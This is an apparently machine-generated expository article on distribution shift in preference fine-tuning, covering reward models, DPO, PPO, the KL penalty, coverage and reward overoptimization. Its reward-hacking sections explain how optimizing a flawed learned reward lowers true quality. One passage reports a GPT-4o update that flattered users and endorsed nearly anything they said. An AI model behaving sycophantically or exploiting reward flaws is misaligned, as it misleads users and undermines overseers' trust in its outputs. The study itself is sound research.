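# Distribution shift in preference fine-tuning: the initial model, the final model and the preference data

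## The three distributions in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. It starts with a model that can already answer questions and follow instructions. Developers then train the model further on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI system. The usual reason for using comparisons, given by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

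The two responses may come from the model being trained, but they may also come from a larger model, another company's model or a mixture of a dozen models. By the end of training, the model's responses differ both from those in the data and from those it gave at the start. The differences between these three sets of responses affect how well the training works.

### A language model as a probability distribution

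A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely.

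In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Most theory of preference fine-tuning treats the complete response as a single action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this a reasonable simplification because the current text and the next token fully determine the new text.

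### From the initial model to the final model

The initial model is usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. The preference data can compare responses from other models. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the responses of many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, is Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. A developer could use this pair to train a third model that would have produced neither response.

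The standard account of how such labels arise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x, y)$, a number for its quality, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

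When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be labeled the better one. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024; ICLR 2025) uses the example of a reward gap of 1, where the better response wins about 73% of the time, so the label is wrong about 27% of the time. At a gap of 3, the error rate falls below 5%. Repeated comparisons reduce the error slowly. If nine judges compared the same two responses at a gap of 1, the majority would still favor the worse one about 6.5% of the time.

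The Bradley-Terry model is an idealization. It rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it assumes a single true reward, although real judges often disagree.

Nobody observes the true reward. In the classical pipeline, developers estimate it by training a separate reward model on the preference data $\mathcal{D}$. Writing $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the reward model minimizes

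$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Developers commonly build the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. The resulting model can score any text, including text quite unlike anything in the data, which is convenient but also causes much of the trouble.

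Developers then train the language model to earn a high learned reward $\hat r$ while staying near the initial model, which the formula calls $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because it serves as the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

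The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by $\beta$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as training moves probability onto responses that the initial model rarely gives. A common algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and uses the scores to adjust the language model.

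Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that for any reward $r$ the penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. It is hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over all possible responses. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the language model itself:

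$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The learned reward is now implicit in the model, as $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the start of training, this quantity is zero for every response because the model is still identical to the initial model. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. The shift can be large. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

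PPO and DPO also train on different responses. PPO uses new responses from the current model, but scores them with a reward model fitted to the preference data. DPO uses only the responses in that data. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that DPO can perform badly when the model's outputs differ from the data, and that PPO can reduce this problem to the extent that its reward model generalizes.

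### Three distributions, three gaps

Let $\mu$ stand for the distribution of responses in the preference data and $\hat\pi$ for the final model. Together with the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that makes three distributions, and hence three pairwise gaps:

- The gap between the final model and the initial model is the distance that training has moved the model. The KL penalty limits this gap.
- The gap between the final model and the data is the *final-data shift*. It governs how much evidence lies behind the learned reward for the responses that the final model gives.
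- The gap between the initial model and the data is the *initial-data shift*. It is there before training begins, and it governs how much the data reveal about the responses that the initial model already gives.

Rashidinejad and Tian base their analysis on both the final-data shift and the initial-data shift, whereas conventional offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset) typically addresses only the final-data shift.

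The early literature on the KL penalty often treated two of these gaps as one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added the penalty partly to keep the model within the range where the learned reward is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave much the same reason, that outputs should stay close to those in the reward model's training data, and Rafailov and colleagues repeated it. This reasoning is sound if the initial model generated the data, because staying close to that model then means staying close to the data. If another model generated the data, the penalty keeps the final model near the initial model's distribution rather than the one that provides the evidence about rewards.

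A small example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with these probabilities:

| Response | Initial model | Preference data | Final model | Final ÷ initial | Final ÷ data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 45 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

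The probabilities in the final column are optimal under the penalized objective with $\beta = 1$ when the learned reward of C exceeds that of A by 0.88, that of B by 0.99 and that of D by 0.59. The final model differs little from the initial model, with a KL divergence of about 0.10, and no response has doubled in probability. The final model differs much more from the data, with a KL divergence of about 1.62, and it gives response C 45 times as often as C appears in the data.

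Out of 1,000 responses in such a dataset, about ten would be C. The final model gives C in almost half its answers, so its quality depends on a reward estimate based on ten examples. Half of the data concern D, which each model gives at most 5% of the time. If the initial model had generated the data, C would have appeared about 250 times, and the final-data shift would have been 0.10, the same as the final model's distance from the initial model. The KL penalty is identical in both cases because its formula does not include the data column.

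Even when the initial model generated the data, a small KL divergence does not rule out extreme changes in the probability of individual responses, because KL is an average. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred and scales all other probabilities down slightly. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, although the response has become ten billion times as likely and almost certainly never appeared in the data. Song and colleagues state more generally that, for a given KL divergence, the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities can be exponentially large.

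### Coverage

The last column of the table is a measure of *coverage*: how often the data contain the responses that a given model would produce. Song and colleagues describe a data distribution $\mu$ as covering a policy $\pi$ when the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

stays below some constant for every prompt and response. The smaller the constant, the better the coverage. Coverage always concerns a particular model, so one dataset can cover the initial model tolerably and the final model poorly. In the example the largest ratio is 25 for the initial model and 45 for the final one. Ratios of this kind also underlie concentrability, the quantity through which theorists connect coverage with the number of comparisons that a method needs.

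A model with just four plausible tokens at each of 100 positions has about $10^{60}$ possible responses, so hardly any long response will appear in a dataset word for word. In practice, the data need to contain responses similar enough for the learned reward to generalize from them. Song and colleagues show that such generalization can lead DPO to an optimal response that is absent from the data, while DPO without it can raise the probability of inferior ones. The four-response table leaves out generalization, so it exaggerates the danger in some cases, but it is still accurate for responses whose quality can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

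Poor coverage can lead to *reward hacking*, in which optimizing a learned reward lowers the true reward or leaves it well below what was attainable. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two types. In Type I, bad responses with little coverage look better than they are. In Type II, good responses with little coverage look worse than they are, so the model becomes less likely to produce them.

### Where the responses come from

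How far the data lie from the initial model depends on who generates the responses. In the original description of DPO, the initial model generates both responses to each prompt. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make the same assumption in their formal setup, so there is no initial-data shift. Rashidinejad and Tian drop the assumption because it excludes the common practice of reusing datasets from other models.

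Rafailov and colleagues had foreseen that practice. They observed that developers would rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one, and may not have access to the model that generated it. In that case, they advised training the initial model on the chosen responses before DPO, to bring it closer to the data.

UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset of this sort. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts and assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. To get responses of many styles and levels of quality, they drew four models at random for each prompt and gave each an extra instruction to vary its behavior. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because the responses come from many models, the data distribution is a blend that matches no single one.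 Some of the 17 models are also proprietary, so a developer cannot look up the probability that they assign to a response. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, cite UltraFeedback as an example of why methods whose guarantees require a known data distribution, or a reference model close to it, often fail to meet those conditions in practice.

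Some recent recipes don't use the initial model's own responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes preference data for 200,000 prompts in which Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, generated every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. The labels depend only on which model wrote the response, so no judge is needed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a different Olmo 3 mix, which combines 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 that a GPT model judged and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. Preference data from other models can help even when imitating those models does not. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's responses made the initial model worse, whereas pairing the same kind of responses with much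 weaker ones gave a useful training signal.

The alternative is to sample responses from the initial model and then score them. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tests both approaches. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a public set of conversations and then used UltraFeedback unchanged. In the Instruct setup, they started from the existing chat versions of these models and used only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The initial model generated five responses to each prompt, a separate scoring model called PairRM ranked them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses.

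Responses sampled from the model in training are usually called *on-policy*, and responses from any other source *off-policy*. Meng and colleagues rightly call their Instruct setup only closer to on-policy. They generated the data in a single pass, so the final-data shift still grows as the model changes during training. Keeping the best and worst of five responses also over-represents the extremes of what the initial model produces. The labels also differ from what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. It treats errors as independent, so more comparisons would average them out, but scoring the same responses again with PairRM would reproduce its mistakes.

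Rashidinejad and Tian used both setups in their experiments to vary the distance between the initial model and the data. The setups also differ in the strength of the initial model. Before doing any preference fine-tuning of their own, Meng and colleagues tested the initial Llama-3-8B models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate was 6.2% in the Base setup and 26.0% in the Instruct setup. A difference in results between the setups may therefore reflect the initial model's strength as well as its distance from the data.

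## The gap between the final model and the data

If the initial model generated the responses in the preference data, the final-data shift is zero when training begins. It then grows because training changes the model's responses, while the labels still cover only the old ones. If other models generated the responses, the shift starts above zero and training can increase it.

### How optimization reaches untested responses

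Each PPO update makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The next batch of samples therefore contains more overrated responses and new variations on them, while the preference data may contain few or none. A judge would rate these responses lower, but no judge reads them during PPO, so the reward model continues to overrate them and the next update makes them more likely still.

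*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This quirk may barely reduce its accuracy on the preference data, where few comparisons depend on whether a response apologizes, but it matters much more once the language model can add an apology to every answer.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the distribution on which developers fit the reward model from the one on which the policy uses it. The prompts can differ between the two as well as the responses. Leaving the prompts aside, suppose the final model gives no response more than $C$ times as often as the data do. Then

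$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \;\le\; C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

In the earlier example with four responses, $C$ was 45. A reward model with a small average squared error on the data could have one up to 45 times as large on the final model's responses. Held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, since they come from the same distribution as the training comparisons. A reward model can do well on them and still fail on the responses that optimization produces. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on post-training, calls overoptimization a problem of measurement rather than generalization, because the learned reward keeps rising even on validation data. That is right about ordinary overfitting, but the failure described here is a failure to generalize to a different distribution of responses.

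### Chance and misspecification

Lambert cites a list of error sources from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of the developers of PPO. The list includes training the policy too hard and two kinds of error in the reward model. Estimation error, which corresponds to chance, occurs when the reward model fits accidental patterns in its training set. Approximation error, which corresponds to misspecification, occurs when the reward model cannot fit the preferences perfectly, however many it is trained on.

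Suppose judges compare a response $n$ times with responses of equal quality whose rewards are already known. Under the Bradley-Terry model, chance gives the estimate of its reward a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.63 after 10 comparisons and 0.13 after 250, the two counts for response C in the earlier example. Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors responses whose rewards were overestimated. Among 100 equally good responses, the one with the highest estimated reward will be overestimated by about 1.6 if each standard error is 0.63, and by about 0.3 if each is 0.13.

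Sometimes the data provide no evidence about how a feature should affect the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that if the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses in each pair. A feature that never differs within a pair has no effect on the loss, so the data don't determine its weight. The policy may still be free to change that feature.

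A misspecified reward model, one that cannot represent the true reward, stays wrong however many labels it is trained on. As an invented example, suppose that the true reward of an answer depends only on its length $\ell$, in hundreds of words, as $r^*(\ell) = 4\ell - \ell^2$. The best length is 200 words, and a 400-word answer has the same reward as an empty one. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent a straight line, $\hat r(\ell) = a\ell$, and that every answer in the data has fewer than 200 words. In that range the longer answer is always better, so the fitted slope is positive. The learned reward therefore keeps rising as the policy learns to write 200 words, then 300, then 400. A million more comparisons of short answers would only estimate the positive slope more precisely. Comparisons of answers between 200 and 400 words would make the slope negative, but then the reward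 model would be wrong about short answers.

A more flexible reward model could represent the whole curve. But the same data would still have no labels above 200 words, so the model's scores there would depend on how it extrapolated. Enlarging a reward model can therefore replace error from limited flexibility with error from extrapolation.

DPO can be misspecified because its implicit reward can only take forms that the language model's parameters allow. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO has unlimited preference data and minimizes its loss exactly, yet the final model has a lower true reward than the initial model. Training on an accurate separate reward model would have raised the true reward. The outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If comparisons of responses 1 and 2 greatly outnumber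 the others, DPO moves the model in the right direction. With other proportions, it moves the model in the wrong direction or leaves it unchanged. Covering every response therefore does not guarantee a good result when the model cannot fit all the comparisons at once.

### The overoptimization curves

Developers had often seen the learned reward rise during training while the responses got worse, but tracking this effect with human judges would have required a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these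 comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured both the proxy and gold scores during training.

They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the initial model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the initial model, the gold reward followed

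$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model ($\beta$ here is not the weight of the KL penalty). Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$ times (about 7.4). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions still held at $n = 60{,}000$.

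The labels in this experiment contained no random errors, so mislabeled pairs can't explain the fall. Nor can a simple form of noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero, the expected gold score at a given proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, \hat x$$

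Further optimization then improves responses less than the proxy score indicates, but it still improves them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution, and give the example of a reward model that treats longer answers as better without limit. This explanation is a plausible interpretation of the curves, but it was not measured directly.

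Other results fit a mixture of chance and misspecification. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached a higher peak gold reward. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the initial model. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

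How much data does a given distance require? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can improve the average reward by more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

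where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple origin. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean. Any response outside the data is, on average, just average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, moving further from the initial model gains nothing.

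To test how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't settle the exact form, but tests with the larger proxies favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. Returns diminish steeply under either form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

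In their theory, however, the true reward levels off rather than falls. The proxy is each response's expected reward given the data, so an untested response gets an average score. Maximizing this proxy under a looser budget cannot lower the expected true reward. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a proxy that scores some untested responses well above average without justification, as neural reward models evidently do.

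DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump. They trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and SLiC, which stops widening that gap once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven strengths of the KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. With weak penalties, the win rate typically peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. The smallest model declined most, and the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in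 $d$ fitted about equally well.

The mechanism differs from PPO's because the DPO loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a dataset of two contradictory comparisons, one in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$. If the probabilities start out equal, the loss is lowest whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ remain equally likely. This is true of a model that splits its answers evenly between them, but also of one that almost always answers $y_3$, which is not in the data. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the comparison became less likely. Such movement is not visible in the usual training statistics. Among Pythia models of a given size, those whose implicit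 reward ranked more pairs correctly did not write better summaries.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among sampled responses. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, but each retraining helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar from their formula, in which splitting a run into $k$ rounds with new labels adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward.

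All these experiments treat the judge's verdict as correct, so they don't account for errors in it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in comparison tests preferred it. If people reward flattery, preference data that better covers the model's responses would not by itself solve the problem.

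### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification, a known statistical problem. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Here the inputs are pairs of responses, and the rule is the judge's preference.

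Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs sampled from policy $\pi$. Training on the initial model's responses leads, with unlimited data, to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $L_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. After some updates the policy has become $\pi_i$, and the parameters it needs are the $\theta^*$ that minimize $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

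$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. The estimate is then inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the right parameters as the data grow. If the model could represent the true reward exactly, the same parameters would minimize both losses, and they could be estimated with enough data. In the length example, $\theta^\circ$ is the positive slope that suits short answers, and $\theta^*$ is the negative slope that suits the policy once it writes more than 200 words.

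New labels for the current policy's responses would solve this, but they are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and multiply the loss on each by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+ \mid x)\, \pi_i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more, and on average the weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own pairs. In the earlier table with four responses, the same rule, with the data distribution in the denominator, gives a comparison of C with A a weight of 45 × 1.2 = 54 and a comparison of A with D a weight of 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. A few comparisons then dominate the fit, and so do their accidental errors. Accordingly, the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight. Importance weighting therefore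 needs more data, but it removes an error that more data alone could not fix.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so training proceeds in rounds. Each round runs PPO for 100,000 samples and then retrains the reward model with new weights. The current policy also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty, because the retrained reward model should now be most accurate on that policy's outputs.

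The first experiment was a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small neural network as the reward model. Ordinary PPO stalled as its reward model lost accuracy, while the corrected version came close to the optimum in three rounds. The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data and evaluate the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

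| Task and model | Initial model | DPO | PPO | Corrected, three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9* | 79.8* |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

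*\*With GRPO, a relative of PPO.*

The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. In a further test on summaries, with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Computing time increased by about 19%.

It is much less clear that the importance weights produced these gains. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, nearly two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points come from a single run, in a setting where repeated runs of the method varied by about 2 points.

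The weights in the language experiments were also far from those in the theory. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so the ratios can become very large. If the current policy made every token in two 106-token responses 10% more likely, the weight would be about 600 million. To limit this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.02 and removes most of the correction they had proved consistent. The toy problem used the full weights and is the better evidence for the theory, while the language experiments mostly support retraining and moving the reference as a practical method. The weights also require the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which developers cannot get for all of a dataset like UltraFeedback.

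### One stray comparison

Rashidinejad and Tian study chance instead, and their example of Type I reward hacking is small enough to follow completely. There are three possible responses, or options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1 and option 3 a true reward of 0. The dataset has $N$ comparisons, each of which pits option 1 against option 2 with probability $1 - 1/N$ and against option 3 with probability $1/N$. The chance that option 3 appears exactly once is

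$$N \cdot \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1} \ge \frac{1}{e}$$

The reward gap is 1, so the judge wrongly prefers option 3 with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. Both events happen with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%.

This lower bound is the same for every $N$, but only because option 3 becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its share of the data stayed fixed, comparisons of it would accumulate and the error would average out. The assumption is still reasonable for language data, where a larger dataset also contains more responses that appear only once.

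The model gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, with each $\theta$ between 0 and 1. No option can therefore be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another. Rashidinejad and Tian also make the problem easier by supposing that an oracle reveals the best values of $\theta$ for options 1 and 2. Only $\theta(3)$ remains to be learned. Since option 1 has kept its initial value of 1, the DPO loss on the stray comparison reduces to

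$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\theta(3) - \theta_0(3)]\big)$$

where $\theta_0(3)$ is the initial value. The loss falls as $\theta(3)$ rises, whatever the value of $\beta$, and no other comparison involves option 3. DPO therefore pushes $\theta(3)$ to its maximum of 1. Increasing $\beta$, which is supposed to hold the model closer to its starting point, makes no difference: one win and no losses imply an infinite reward under the Bradley-Terry model, and only the cap on $\theta$ stops the climb.

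How much harm this does depends on option 2 and the initial model, for which Rashidinejad and Tian give two versions:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Expected true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Instance 1: true rewards** | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Initial model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best attainable | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| After DPO | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **Instance 2: true rewards** | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
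| Initial model | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Best attainable | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In Instance 1, DPO improves the model but misses much of the available gain. Option 3 already had the maximum $\theta$ at the start, so gradient training would have left it there and reached the same 0.42 even without the stray comparison. A correct label would have brought the model to 0.58. In Instance 2, the initial model is already as good as it can be, and the wrong label makes it worse. The KL divergence between the initial and final models is only about 0.10, so staying close to the initial model does not prevent this decline.

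Rashidinejad and Tian prove that SimPO, which has no reference model, fails in both instances. IPO fails in Instance 1, and χPO fails in Instance 2 at low $\beta$, although it penalizes distance from the initial model more heavily than DPO. A setting with three options that share no features is very different from a language model, which might infer from similar responses that option 3 is poor. On the other hand, the cap on $\theta$ and the help from the oracle both limit the damage. Without the cap, the loss on that one comparison would keep falling as probability moved from option 1 to option 3.

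Instance 2 also shows why we can't tell the two types of reward hacking apart by their outcome. The initial model deteriorates, which is usually associated with Type II, but this is Type I because the cause is a bad option that looked better than it was.

Training also creates only part of the gap between the final model and the data. With $N = 1{,}000$, option 3 makes up about one in 2,000 of the responses in the dataset. The final model in Instance 1 gives option 3 roughly 840 times as often as the dataset does, but the initial model already gave it about 670 times as often.

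## The gap between the initial model and the data

The initial-data shift exists before the first training step, so no choice of KL penalty can prevent it. It usually comes from reusing datasets or taking responses from stronger models. It can also arise when a developer collects comparisons of its own model's responses and then retrains that model on new demonstrations, because the compared responses came from the old version.

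Sometimes only one response in each pair comes from a source other than the model being trained. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) train a model to recall the content of a set of documents. The chosen response is a reference answer based on the documents, and the rejected response is the model's own.

When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning the initial model on the chosen responses. This closes only part of the gap, because it leaves out the rejected responses, which may remain very unlikely under the new initial model.

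### Measuring the gap

The obvious measure is the likelihood of the data under the initial model. Averaged over the responses in the data, the negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + H(\mu)$$

The average negative log-likelihood of the data under the initial model is the distance between the data and the model plus the entropy of the data, which is large when the responses are varied. A low likelihood can therefore mean that the data are far from the model or that they are diverse. A sensible baseline is the likelihood of the model's own samples on the same prompts.

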